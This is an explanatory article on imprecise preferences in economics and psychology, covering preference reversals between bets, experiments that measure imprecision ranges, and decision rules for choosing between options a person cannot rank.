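# Imprecise preferences: a middle position between fixed and constructed values

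## What does it mean for a preference to be imprecise?

A preference is imprecise when a person is sure how an option compares with some alternatives but unsure how it compares with others that lie between them. Suppose someone holds a bet with a one in three chance of winning ¥45 and nothing otherwise, and can swap it for cash. They are sure they would keep the bet if offered ¥5 and sure they would swap it for ¥25, but at ¥12 they cannot say which they prefer. They know the odds exactly but are unsure what the bet is worth to them.

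Standard economic theory does not allow for this hesitation. It assumes that a person either prefers one of any two options or regards them as exactly equal, so there must be a single sum at which this person's preference switches, even if they cannot name it. Many psychologists reply that no such sum exists until somebody asks for it. A smaller group of economists and psychologists takes a middle position, that the person has real preferences about ¥5 and ¥25 and is unsure only about a range of sums in between.

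Suppose the doubt starts at ¥9 and ends at ¥17. The values between these points are the person's imprecision range for the bet. In general, an imprecision range is the set of values, on a stated scale, at which a person is unsure whether they prefer an option or that value. The comparisons with ¥5 and ¥25 belong to the stable core, which contains the comparisons that a person is sure about and that should come out the same under any fair procedure. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, define the range by a task. A participant compares an object with a list of sums and says, for each sum, whether they are sure they prefer the object, sure they prefer the money, or not sure. An unbroken run of "not sure" answers is an imprecision interval. Other writers use the word "imprecision" more loosely. Bayrak and Hey (2020), in *Understanding Preference Imprecision*,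 found it used alongside vagueness, incompleteness, randomness, indecisiveness and "thick indifference curves", some of which are theoretical constructs and some of which an experimenter can observe. An advantage of the task definition is that participants can report their doubt directly.

Most methods of recording preferences require a single value and don't allow a range. The certainty equivalent of a bet is the guaranteed sum a person regards as exactly as good as the bet. For the probability equivalent, the experimenter fixes a large prize, say ¥100, and the person states the chance of winning it that would be exactly as good as the bet. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get a good, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. For a bet, these are a buying price and a selling price. Experimenters can also have people choose between two bets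 without stating a value for either.

Economists have usually assumed that choosing, pricing and rating give the same preference order, an assumption called procedure invariance. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), compares it to weighing two objects. A pan balance shows which object is heavier, a sliding scale gives the weight of each, and we expect both instruments to put the objects in the same order.

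### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People's choices between bets can imply different preferences from the prices they put on those bets. In earlier work, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic had noticed that choices followed the probabilities, while prices followed the amounts of money. For *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they therefore built pairs of bets that would set choices against prices. Each pair had a P-bet, which offers a high chance of a modest prize, and a $-bet, which offers a low chance of a large prize. In one pair, the P-bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $-bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

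In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair and rated how strongly they preferred the one they had picked. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each. They picked the P-bet about half the time, and when they did, they usually priced the $-bet higher. This is a standard reversal, and 127 of the 173 made one for every pair in which they had chosen the P-bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made one.

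Two further experiments varied the conditions. In one, students stated buying prices for bets from 49 pairs. In the other, 14 students played for real money. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, gives the results as shares of all the choices people made:

| Experiment | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals | Choice and price agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
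| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

Prices of $-bets fell much more than prices of P-bets when people were buying rather than selling. For $-bets, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value and buying prices a few cents below it. For P-bets, selling prices were 7 cents below expected value and buying prices were 44 cents below. The two experiments used different bets, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the price of a $-bet can vary over a much wider range.

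When the bets were real, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the students a reason to price honestly. A roulette wheel produced a random offer for each bet. If the offer matched or beat the student's price, the student sold at the offer, and otherwise the student played the bet. As Braga explains, someone whose certainty equivalent is £3 does best to state £3, because with a higher price they might miss an offer they would have liked, and with a lower one they might have to sell for less than the bet is worth to them. So the selling price should equal the certainty equivalent, and the person should choose the bet they priced higher.

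The experimenters then tried to talk eleven of the fourteen students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter showed them how they could keep losing points. The experimenter could sell them the $-bet at the high price they had set, swap it for the P-bet they said they preferred, buy that back at the lower price they had set, and start again. Two refused to change anything. The nine who changed an answer may have been unsure from the start, but they may also have yielded to pressure, because the interviews grew more directive the longer a student held out.

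Economists suspected that preference reversals were an artefact of the psychologists' experiments. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed, in their own words, to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. According to Braga, students in their experiment reversed 56% of their choices of P-bets when pay was fixed and 70% when the stakes were real.

Could plain carelessness explain all this? Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what it would imply. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P-bet, the same in both tasks, and suppose people sometimes report the wrong order, at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. Write a for the share of cases in which both answers favour the P-bet, b for standard reversals, c for opposite reversals and d for cases in which both answers favour the $-bet. The error rates then cancel out:

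p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability, but the three experiments gave values of 0.27 or more. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where standard and opposite reversals should be equally common, and they plainly are not. Errors that are equally likely in either direction therefore cannot produce the pattern, but the calculation does not rule out errors that are more likely in one direction.

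### Misread, constructed or imprecise

Slovic repeats Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The second umpire represents the idea that people know their values directly, the way they know the multiplication table. Preference reversals are hard to reconcile with that idea. People still defend the views that the other two represent, but none of the three represents the view that preferences are imprecise.

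On the measurement-error view, a person has an exact value, much as they have a body temperature, and each procedure is a thermometer with its own bias. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered a plausible explanation of the bias in pricing. They proposed that people start from the amount to win and adjust downwards by too little. A P-bet needs hardly any adjustment and a $-bet needs a lot, so people overprice the $-bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, also found that reversals came mainly from people overpricing $-bets, meaning that they priced the bet at a sum they would rather have than the bet. On the measurement-error view, someone recording preferences should look for the least biased procedure, correct for any remaining bias, and report one figure. But it is hard to tell which procedure is biased. Slovic points out that showing a price is too high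 relative to a choice does not show that the choice was the true preference.

On the construction view, people have no hidden figure for what an option is worth to them. Slovic argues that they have no master list of preferences to consult and work out an answer when asked, using whatever strategy the question invites. He restricts the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and gambles. People still start from something, and Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, describe them as building specific preferences out of more basic values. Consistent answers are weak evidence against the view, because an arbitrary number can set a person's first valuation and later ones can line up sensibly behind it, a pattern behavioural economists call coherent arbitrariness. If preferences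 are constructed, someone recording them has no earlier figure to recover, and an answer has only as much authority as the process that produced it. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, liken the work to architecture instead of archaeology and propose a "building code" for it, a set of guidelines against faults in how people put their answers together.

The imprecision view keeps part of both the fixed-value and constructed-value views. In *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, Butler and Loomes describe a person who is confident at both ends of a scale and unsure in between, but whom an experimenter asks for a single point. Such a person may reasonably look for a reference point, such as an alternative that is obviously better or worse, and their answer may move towards it. Butler and Loomes (2007) had already applied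 the same idea to preference reversals in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*. Someone who accepts this view can record the comparisons a person is sure of from any fair procedure. But a stated price of ¥12 for the bet at the start of this section shows only that ¥12 lies somewhere in the person's range, and it looks more exact than that because of how the question was put. It would be better to ask for the two ends of the range as well.

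Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation* (1991) traces such disagreements to disciplines' different assumptions about what there is to elicit, and warns against reading too much or too little into people's answers. If the imprecision view is right, both mistakes are common, such as treating ¥12 as the person's exact value (too much) or dismissing their refusal of ¥5 as a product of the question (too little).

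### What would count against a range

A defender of the imprecision view can explain away any inconsistency by saying that it must have fallen inside the range. To be worth testing, the view has to make claims that could fail. It makes three such claims, and any one of them could fail without the others.

One claim is that the range exists and can be measured. Cubitt and colleagues describe a sceptical objection: a participant who guesses that the experimenter is interested in imprecision may report a small range around a value that is in fact exact, since there is no penalty for doing so. A real range should vary with the bet in a way that makes sense, and should appear again when the experimenter repeats the question.

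The containment claim is that the elicitation procedure changes answers only inside the imprecision range. A person whose range for a bet runs from ¥9 to ¥17 might sell it for ¥16, buy it for ¥10 and switch from bet to cash at ¥13, but they should never price it at ¥22. The claim also restricts reversals. Suppose a person is sure that they prefer a P-bet to a $-bet, and their range for the P-bet stops at ¥15. They are then sure that they prefer ¥16 to the P-bet. If sure preferences are transitive, they also surely prefer ¥16 to the $-bet, and cannot price the $-bet at ¥16 without contradicting a sure preference. Large reversals should therefore disappear wherever the choice is sure.

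In the 1971 study, students rated the strength of each choice from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). Their P-bet choices averaged 3.10 when they later reversed them and 3.06 when they did not. If the reversals came from doubtful choices, the reversed choices should have had lower ratings. However, the scale had no "not sure" option, and a person may report a strong preference without having settled on it, so the ratings do not refute containment, though they make it risky to assume.

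The remaining claim is that the procedure pulls the answer in a predictable direction within the range. Without this pull, imprecision would amount to error with no consistent direction, which Lichtenstein and Slovic had ruled out. People may lean towards the top of their range when selling and towards the bottom when buying, which would matter most for bets with wide ranges. The buying and selling results give this some support. Under expected utility theory, on which people pick the bet with the highest probability-weighted utility, reversals are impossible with selling prices but possible with buying prices, because a buyer's payment is subtracted from every outcome of the bet. Yet standard reversals were more frequent when people sold. A pull towards the top of a wide range would produce this result, which expected utility theory does not explain.

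## How is the width of the range measured?

Some experimenters measure an imprecision range with a table that shows all the sums of money at once, and others offer the sums one at a time. Both methods usually rely on people to report their doubt honestly, because participants aren't paid for answering "not sure" accurately. Experimental economists normally avoid such unpaid answers.

### Tables and cursors

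*Experimental comparison of individual behavior under risk and under uncertainty* (Cohen, Jaffray and Said, 1987) used an early version of the table. Each row paired the same bet with a different sure sum. Participants could say that they preferred the bet, preferred the money, considered the two equal, or were uncertain. According to Bayrak's *Preference Cloud Theory* (2016), some participants misunderstood these answers, so Cohen and colleagues merged "equal" and "uncertain" into one interval. They took its midpoint as the certainty equivalent and studied the midpoints, not the widths. Only 10% of participants showed any imprecision, the lowest share in the literature according to Bayrak.

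Butler and Loomes (1988), in *Decision difficulty and imprecise preferences*, offered the sums one at a time to more than 100 paid participants. The next sum was higher if a participant chose the bet and lower if they chose the money, so the offers closed in on the bet's value. At each step, participants also showed how confident they felt by moving a cursor to one of 51 positions between "very confident" and "very unsure".

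The four bets had the same expected value, £6, but very different prizes:

| Chance of winning | Prize | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | £7.50 | £3.00 |
| 60% | £10 | £4.90 |
| 40% | £15 | £7.35 |
| 20% | £30 | £12.00 |

The range of doubt widened as the prize grew and the chance of winning fell, but four bets are too few to separate the two effects. Butler and Loomes thought that the balance between the probabilities mattered too. They also noticed that most people rounded their valuations to the nearest 50 pence, although they could have answered to the penny. People may have rounded because they had no exact value, or because they had one and wanted to save effort.

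A cursor records degrees of confidence, so the experimenter still has to decide how much confidence counts as being sure. In their 2007 study of preference reversals, Butler and Loomes replaced the cursor with four possible answers, ranging from definitely preferring one option to definitely preferring the other.

### A paid switch point inside an unpaid range

To measure the width itself, Cubitt and colleagues use a table with a row for each sum of money, in steps of 50 pence, between the worst and best prizes of a bet. The table has three columns: sure they prefer the bet, not sure, and sure they prefer the money. Participants first draw a line down the rows where they are sure of the bet and another down the rows where they are sure of the money. If this leaves a gap, they draw a third line through it in the "not sure" column. Finally, they mark the point at which they would switch from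 the bet to the money, even if it lies among the rows they are unsure about.

Suppose a bet offers a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17, and someone is sure they prefer the bet to any sum up to £23 and sure they prefer £27 or more to the bet. Their "not sure" band runs from £23.50 to £26.50, so it is £3 wide, or one sixth of the £18 difference between the two prizes. If they then put their switch point between £24 and £24.50, the experimenters record a certainty equivalent of £24, which is £1 below the middle of the band.

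At the end of the session, the experimenters drew one table and one row at random for each participant and gave them whatever they had chosen in that row. This is a form of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which rewards honesty in the same way as Lichtenstein and Slovic's roulette wheel. The person in the example would receive £24.50 if the £24.50 row came up and would play the bet if the £24 row did. Participants' earnings therefore depend on where they switch but not on the width of the band.

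When the row that counted lay inside someone's interval, Cohen and colleagues instead picked the bet or the money at random. Cubitt and colleagues rejected this method because it adds a second gamble. People who enjoy gambles might then report a wider interval, and people who dislike them a narrower one, regardless of how unsure they are. Cubitt and colleagues also preferred a table to a step-by-step search because a table lets participants see their whole interval and correct it, for example if choosing a switch point settles some of their doubts.

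The experiment took place at the University of Nottingham with 82 participants, three of whom gave answers the experimenters could not interpret. The remaining 79 each valued roughly half of a set of 33 bets. The bets formed seven sequences. One lowered all the prizes together, another spread them apart, and five kept the prizes fixed and changed the probabilities. Participants valued 14 of the bets twice, with other bets and about 15 minutes of different tasks in between.

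### Which bets have wide ranges

On average, 87% of participants reported a range for each bet, with the share going from 61% to 100% depending on the bet. A person's average width was typically a little over £4, but it varied from zero for one person to more than £9 for another. Cubitt and colleagues found no link between a person's average width and their gender or attitude to risk.

The width of the range depended much more on the gap between the prizes than on their size. When all the prizes fell by the same amount, the average width hardly changed. When the gap between the best and worst prize grew from £4 to £24, the average width grew from about £1 to about £6, staying at 25–27% of the gap.

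Ranges were also wider for bets that were further from certainty. For most bets with two prizes, Cubitt and colleagues measured this distance as the probability of the less likely prize. It is 0.4 for the bet on £35 or £17, and would be 0.05 if one of the prizes had a 95% chance. For the other bets, they used a triangle whose corners stand for getting the best, middle or worst outcome for sure. If p₁ is the probability of the best outcome and p₃ that of the worst, the distance to the nearest corner is the smallest of these three numbers:

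√(p₁² + p₃²), √((1 − p₁)² + p₃²), √(p₁² + (1 − p₃)²)

The average width was around 15% of the gap between the prizes for bets near a corner, and around 25% for the bets furthest from any corner. Distance from certainty accounted for about three quarters of the variation in this percentage across all the bets.

Repeating a bet did not consistently widen or narrow the range. Of the 14 repeated bets, seven had a wider average range the second time and seven a narrower one, and only one of these changes was statistically significant. The average change was about half of 1%. If choosing a switch point helped people make up their minds, as some readers of the study had suggested it might, the ranges should have narrowed on the second attempt. But the sessions lasted only about 90 minutes, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a range lasts for weeks or months.

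The switch points were usually close to the middle of the range. They differed significantly from the midpoint for 11 of the 33 bets, and were below it for ten of those. When a bet had a small chance of winning, people tended to switch nearer the bottom of their range, and for one bet that was almost certain to pay, they switched nearer the top. In both cases the switch point moved towards the most likely outcome. Taking the midpoint as the certainty equivalent, as Cohen and colleagues did, would therefore slightly overvalue bets with a small chance of winning.

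### What the width predicts

If a range reflects real doubt, people should value bets less consistently when their ranges are wide. Cubitt and colleagues tested this with the 14 repeated bets. For each bet, they calculated how much each person's certainty equivalent changed between the two attempts, took the standard deviation of these changes across people, and compared it with the average width of the range. Average width accounted for 82% of the variation in this standard deviation between bets (R² = 0.82).

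Some of this could be due to the bets, since widely spaced prizes leave more room both for doubt and for inconsistent answers. But when the researchers looked at individual answers and controlled for the prizes and probabilities, wider ranges still went with larger changes in value. So an unpaid report predicts behaviour when money is at stake, though this doesn't prove that doubt causes the changes, because something else could produce both.

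The width was much worse at predicting violations of expected utility theory. Butler and Loomes had claimed that a simple model of imprecise preferences could explain more of these violations than any one of the more elaborate theories. One example is the common ratio effect. Suppose someone prefers a sure £22.50 to a good chance of £30. Under expected utility theory, they should still prefer the £22.50 if the chances of both prizes shrink by the same factor. In the Nottingham experiment, 79% of participants put a higher value on the safer option when it was certain, but only 31% did when both chances were small.

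If imprecision caused such switches, people with wider ranges should have switched more often. Cubitt and colleagues found this link in only one of four comparisons between neighbouring pairs of bets in the common ratio sequence. They found no significant link in the four comparisons for the common consequence effect, a similar violation in which the same amount of probability moves from a middle prize to nothing in both bets.

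They also tested betweenness, the principle that a mixture of two bets should be worth no more than the better bet and no less than the worse one. Of 39 participants, 35 violated it somewhere in a sequence of five options. Width was related to violations in only one part of the sequence, where people with wider ranges violated the principle less often.

These results are evidence against imprecision as the main cause of the violations. They are weaker evidence against the containment claim, which is about where a person's conflicting answers lie, not how many conflicts they have. Testing containment would require checking whether both answers fell inside that person's own range, but the regressions compared only widths.

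### Could "not sure" be an artefact?

The main objection to all these measurements is that people with exact values may report some doubt because they lose nothing by doing so. Cubitt and colleagues reply that the ranges vary sensibly with the bets, remain stable when people repeat a bet, and predict how much paid valuations will vary.

The constant share of 25–27% is weak evidence for this reply, because the number of rows in a table depended on the gap between the prizes, from nine rows for a £4 gap to 49 for a £24 gap. A participant who marked about a quarter of the rows each time would produce a constant share without feeling any doubt. This habit would also persist when the task was repeated, so stable answers don't rule it out.

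The effect of distance from certainty is harder to explain away. In the common ratio and common consequence sequences, the gap between the prizes stayed the same while the probabilities changed, yet the ranges were narrower near certainty. A participant who always marked a quarter of the rows would not produce that pattern. Participants would find the link with paid valuations even harder to fake, because they would have to know in advance which valuations they were going to change. Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024), in *Measuring decision confidence*, found that unpaid reports of confidence closely matched how people divided the chances between options when they could let a paid random draw choose for them. So people's reports seem to contain information about their doubt, although some people may still exaggerate the width of their range.

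### Making exaggeration costly

Bayrak and Kriström (2016), in *Is there a valuation gap?*, tried to give people a financial reason to report their range accurately. Participants state either a single price or an interval for an item without knowing whether they will be its buyer or its seller. The experimenter then assigns the role by chance and draws a market price. A buyer has to buy if the price is inside or below their interval, and a seller has to sell if it is inside or above. Because participants could end up in either role, they have to think about both the top of the interval, which is the most they might pay, and the bottom, which is the least they might receive.

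Bayrak explains the incentives with a person whose true range is $5 to $10:

| Stated range | Possible result |
|---|---|
| $3 to $10 | As a seller, they may have to sell for less than $5 |
| $5 to $12 | As a buyer, they may have to pay more than $10 |
| $7 to $10 | As a seller, they miss a chance to sell for between $5 and $7 |
| $5 to $8 | As a buyer, they miss a chance to buy for between $8 and $10 |

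Someone who states too wide a range can lose money, but there is no real penalty for stating one that is too narrow. Bayrak assumes that a person regards every sum inside their range as just as good as the item, so missing a sale at a price inside it, such as $6, leaves them no worse off. He accepts that stating any single price inside the range works as well as stating the whole range. At best, the procedure gives a minimum width for a person's range. This is still useful, because the sceptic worries that people exaggerate how wide their ranges are.

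The penalty for exaggerating was also tiny in practice. Prices ran from 1 to 30 Swedish kronor, and only one of four items counted for payment. Suppose someone who valued an item at exactly 15 kronor stated a range of 12 to 18. As a buyer, they would lose 1, 2 or 3 kronor at prices of 16, 17 or 18, and as a seller they would lose the same amounts at 14, 13 or 12. The average loss over all prices is 0.2 kronor if the item counts, or 0.05 kronor (less than one US cent) before anyone knows which item will count.

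The other weakness is that the experiment was small. Only 13 people were in the group that did not know their role. Depending on the item, between 46% and 62% of them gave an interval, even though they could always give a single price.

The clearest results are for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 30 kronor. Among people who knew their role and had to state a single price, sellers asked for 20.2 kronor on average and buyers offered 12.5. In the group that did not know their role, the average range ran from 12.5 to 18.2 kronor. The buyers' prices did not differ significantly from the bottom of that range, nor did the sellers' prices from the top. This fits the containment claim, but the tests compare different groups of people rather than each person's price with their own range. They could also have missed a sizeable difference because one group had only 13 people.

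Bayrak and Kriström also found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared when people knew their role but could answer with an interval. For the lottery ticket, the lowest price sellers would accept averaged 14.3 kronor and the highest price buyers would pay averaged 14.5. Comparing these prices is reasonable because they determine whether a trade happens, but they are also the closest ends of the two intervals. The measured gap would have shrunk even if each group had kept its own average price in mind and only added a few kronor on each side.

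### Money scales and probability scales

A range in pounds measures a person's doubt about a bet only in terms of money. If an experimenter instead asked for a probability equivalent, such as the chance of winning £50 that the person considers as good as the bet, the range would be in percentage points. Butler and Loomes used both scales in 2007 and found different patterns of imprecision on each.

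A range measured in money can't easily be converted into one measured in probability, or the reverse. To convert the range from £23.50 to £26.50, we would need to know exactly what chance of £50 the person regards as equal to £23.50, and they may be unsure about that too. So a person's range for one bet might be wider than their range for another when measured in money, but narrower when measured in probability.

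Because of this, Cubitt and colleagues do not treat their widths as a property of the bets alone. The choice of scale also limits what we can conclude about expected utility theory from their experiment. They inferred preferences from certainty equivalents and measured doubt in pounds, while Butler and Loomes had measured it in probabilities. The weak link between width and violations of the theory could therefore be specific to money valuations.

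## What settles a choice inside the range?

A person who is unsure between two options often has to choose one anyway. A completion rule is whatever turns their doubt into a single answer, such as tossing a coin or keeping what they already have.

One example is a choice between a P-bet that pays ¥24 with a 70% chance and a $-bet that pays ¥80 with a 25% chance. The $-bet has the higher average payoff, at ¥20 against ¥16.80, but it pays nothing three times out of four. Before asking how an unsure person chooses between them, we need to describe exactly what that person is sure about. Two descriptions are common, one based on intervals and the other on sets of utilities.

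### Thresholds and intervals

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 as a model of preferences with a margin of error. Every option has a score, and a person prefers one option to another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of ¥3, they prefer an option worth ¥14 to one worth ¥10, but cannot rank either of them against one worth ¥12. Exact equality would rule out this pattern, because if the ¥12 option were exactly as good as each of the other two, those two would have to be equally good.

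A single threshold does not fit what people report about bets. Anyone can rank ¥10 against ¥11, but the same person may be unsure of a bet's value over a range of many yuan. In the Nottingham experiment, the range also widened as the gap between the prizes grew.

Peter Fishburn's interval orders allow for this by giving each option its own interval. A person prefers one option to another only if the first option's whole interval lies above the second's. Suppose someone's interval is ¥11.76 to ¥16.80 for the P-bet and ¥5 to ¥20 for the $-bet. A sure sum is a single point, so they prefer ¥17 to the P-bet and ¥21 to either bet. The bets' intervals overlap, so the person cannot rank the two bets.

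But intervals sometimes overlap even when the choice is obvious. If the P-bet's prize rises from ¥24 to ¥25, its interval becomes ¥12.25 to ¥17.50, which overlaps with the old one. An interval order therefore leaves the two bets unranked, although nobody would hesitate between a 70% chance of ¥25 and a 70% chance of ¥24.

### A set of utilities

A utility function gives each sum of money a number for how good it is. Under expected utility theory, a person has one such function and values a bet by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness, the axiom that a person can compare every pair of options. He thought it was perhaps the most questionable of the theory's axioms, even as a standard for rational choice. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio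 Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that, if preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, a set of utility functions can represent them exactly. The person prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every function in the set.

The intervals above come from a set of this kind. It contains all the power utilities u(x) = xʳ with an exponent r between ½ and 1. With u(x) = x, only the average payoff matters. With u(x) = √x, winning ¥80 is only about 1.8 times as good as winning ¥24, so a high chance of winning counts for more. For a bet with a chance p of winning x, the certainty equivalent c and the probability equivalent q (here, the chance of winning ¥100) follow from these equations:

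cʳ = p·xʳ, so c = x·p^(1/r)

q·100ʳ = p·xʳ, so q = p·(x/100)ʳ

| | u(x) = x | u(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet as a sure sum | ¥16.80 | ¥11.76 |
| $-bet as a sure sum | ¥20.00 | ¥5.00 |
| P-bet as a chance of ¥100 | 16.8% | 34.3% |
| $-bet as a chance of ¥100 | 20.0% | 22.4% |

The $-bet is better with u(x) = x and the P-bet is better with u(x) = √x, so the bets are unranked. The order changes at an exponent of about 0.855, where both bets are worth ¥15.80. But a 70% chance of ¥25 is better than a 70% chance of ¥24 under every utility function in the set, so the set avoids the problem with intervals.

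The table also shows why the bet with the wider range on one scale can have the narrower range on another. In money, the range is ¥15 wide for the $-bet and about ¥5 wide for the P-bet. As a chance of winning ¥100, it is 2.4 percentage points wide for the $-bet and 17.5 for the P-bet. The range is narrow when the bet resembles what the person is comparing it with. The $-bet's prize of ¥80 is close to ¥100, so the exponent hardly affects what chance of winning ¥100 is worth as much as the bet. The P-bet is closer to a sure sum than the $-bet is, so the exponent affects its cash value less.

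In this example the person knows the odds but is unsure about their attitude to risk. People can also be unsure about the odds. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in tastes, represented by a set of utilities, from indecisiveness in beliefs, represented by a set of probabilities. Some completion rules were designed for doubt about tastes and others for doubt about beliefs, but most can be used for both.

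### Rules for choosing between unranked bets

A person might choose at random, either by tossing a coin or by going by whatever attitude to risk comes to mind at that moment. In the second case, if every exponent between ½ and 1 is equally likely to come to mind, they choose the P-bet 71% of the time, because it is the better bet for all exponents below 0.855. Raising the P-bet's prize to ¥25 would increase this to 77%, but would make no difference to someone who tosses a coin.

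**Keeping the status quo.** Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, assumes that people keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative, and calls this assumption inertia. Under it, if two people have the same preferences but one holds the P-bet and the other holds the $-bet, neither will swap. The holder of the $-bet would want more than ¥20 for it, while someone with cash would pay less than ¥5 for it.

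Bewley's own theory is about beliefs. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an event is between one in six and one in three. They would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens only for less than 17 cents, and would sell one only for more than 33 cents. Two people would bet against each other only if one person's lowest probability for the event were above the other's highest. Bewley suggests that this is why people who disagree about the future so rarely bet on it. If someone is choosing between two bets and starts with neither, inertia does not settle the choice, and Bewley accepts that preferences alone cannot predict it.

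**Weighting the two ends.** A person could also value each bet by giving a fixed weight α to the low end of its range and 1 − α to the high end, a rule that goes back to Leonid Hurwicz. With equal weights, the P-bet is worth ¥14.28 and the $-bet ¥12.50, and the P-bet is worth more for any α above 0.32. But the ranking can change if the bets are valued in chances of winning rather than money. A cautious person with α = 0.9 values the P-bet at ¥12.26 and the $-bet at ¥6.50. If they instead value the bets as chances of winning ¥100, the P-bet is worth 18.5% and the $-bet 20.2%, so with the same α they choose the $-bet.

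Bayrak and Hey (2017), in *Expected Utility Theory with Imprecise Probability Perception*, apply the weights to probabilities. In their model people have an exact utility function but only a vague sense of what a number like 70% means, so they treat a stated probability p as a range from p − β to p + β. A simple version sets β = ψp(1 − p), where ψ is higher for people who are less used to probabilities. The range is widest at 50% and disappears at 0% and 100%, which fits the narrower ranges near certainty in the Nottingham data. The value of a bet in a choice is then

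α(p − β)u(x) + (1 − α)(p + β)u(x)

For example, with ψ = 0.4, a person treats 70% as a range from 61.6% to 78.4%, and 25% as a range from 17.5% to 32.5%. If their utility function is u(x) = x, they choose the P-bet only if α is above about 0.9. A seller's worst case is that the bet would have won, so the two ends of the range swap places. Bayrak and Hey use this swap to explain preference reversals.

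**Randomising to hedge.** People may also randomise on purpose, in case they are wrong about their own tastes. As a rough illustration, suppose someone knows that one of the two utilities in the table is theirs, but not which. Choosing the P-bet costs them ¥3.20 if their utility is u(x) = x, and choosing the $-bet costs them ¥6.76 if it is u(x) = √x. If they choose the P-bet with a probability of 68%, their average loss is about ¥2.17 in both cases, so their worst-case average loss is smaller than with either bet alone.

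Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, give a general model of such behaviour. The person decides how likely they are to choose each option z, and picks the probabilities p(z) that make this sum as large as possible:

Σ [p(z)u(z) − c(p(z))]

The penalty c rises faster as p(z) grows, so it is larger in total when the probability is all on one option than when it is spread out. Fudenberg and colleagues show that choosing this way is equivalent to being uncertain about one's true utility and averse to that uncertainty.

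A person could also pick one utility arbitrarily and stick to it. *Choices without preferences* (2025), which treats forming preferences and acting on them as separate parts of rational choice, calls this a coherently arbitrary policy. Someone who picked an exponent of 0.7 would always choose the P-bet, and someone who picked 0.9 would always choose the $-bet, so both would seem to an observer to have exact preferences.

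### Asking the same question again

The rules predict different behaviour when an experimenter repeats a question about two unranked bets:

| Rule | Same question several times in a row | Person already holds one of the bets | Would pay a little for a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | Answers vary | No effect | No |
| Status quo | Any first answer, then the same one | Keeps that bet | No |
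| Fixed weight | Same answer every time | No effect | No |
| Hedging | Answers vary on purpose | No effect | Yes |

People's answers often vary. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) review one of their experiments, in which participants knowingly answered the same question several times in a row. 71% gave different answers, almost only when neither option was clearly better, as we would expect if a stable core surrounds the range. When participants could take a sure sum, take an even chance of $20 or nothing, or leave the decision between them to chance, on average they wanted to randomise for every sure sum from $5.30 to $12.

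Some of this looks deliberate. Participants thought for a long time when a question first appeared and hardly at all when it was repeated, as if they were carrying out a plan. In the same experiment, 29% paid for a coin toss, although someone who simply picks at random would have no reason to pay for one. However, many people do not randomise at all. In another experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, people made each decision 20 times. Some mixed their answers in every kind of task, and others gave the same answer every time a question was repeated, so no single completion rule describes everyone.

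The results do not fit the hedging formula perfectly. If each option has one utility, people should mix most when the utilities are close, but differences in expected utility did little to predict who would mix and when. A set of utilities could explain this, because two bets can be far apart on every function a person considers plausible and still be hard to rank. With u(x) = √x, for example, the P-bet is worth more than twice as much as the $-bet. But randomising does not prove that a person's preferences are incomplete. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that someone who can rank everything but does not follow expected utility theory might simply like mixtures.

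### Can a trader exploit someone with unranked options?

Critics of incomplete preferences argue that a trader could lead someone through a series of acceptable swaps to an outcome that is surely worse than where they began. Philosophers call this a money pump. The table shows four swaps, with the certainty equivalents before and after each one:

| Swap | With u(x) = x | With u(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|
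| ¥24 at 70% for ¥80 at 25% | ¥16.80 → ¥20.00 | ¥11.76 → ¥5.00 |
| ¥80 at 25% for ¥11 at 70% | ¥20.00 → ¥7.70 | ¥5.00 → ¥5.39 |
| ¥11 at 70% for ¥31 at 25% | ¥7.70 → ¥7.75 | ¥5.39 → ¥1.94 |
| ¥31 at 25% for ¥4 at 70% | ¥7.75 → ¥2.80 | ¥1.94 → ¥1.96 |

Each swap is an improvement under one of the two utilities, so the person never accepts a bet that is surely worse than the one they hold. But they end up with a 70% chance of ¥4 instead of a 70% chance of ¥24.

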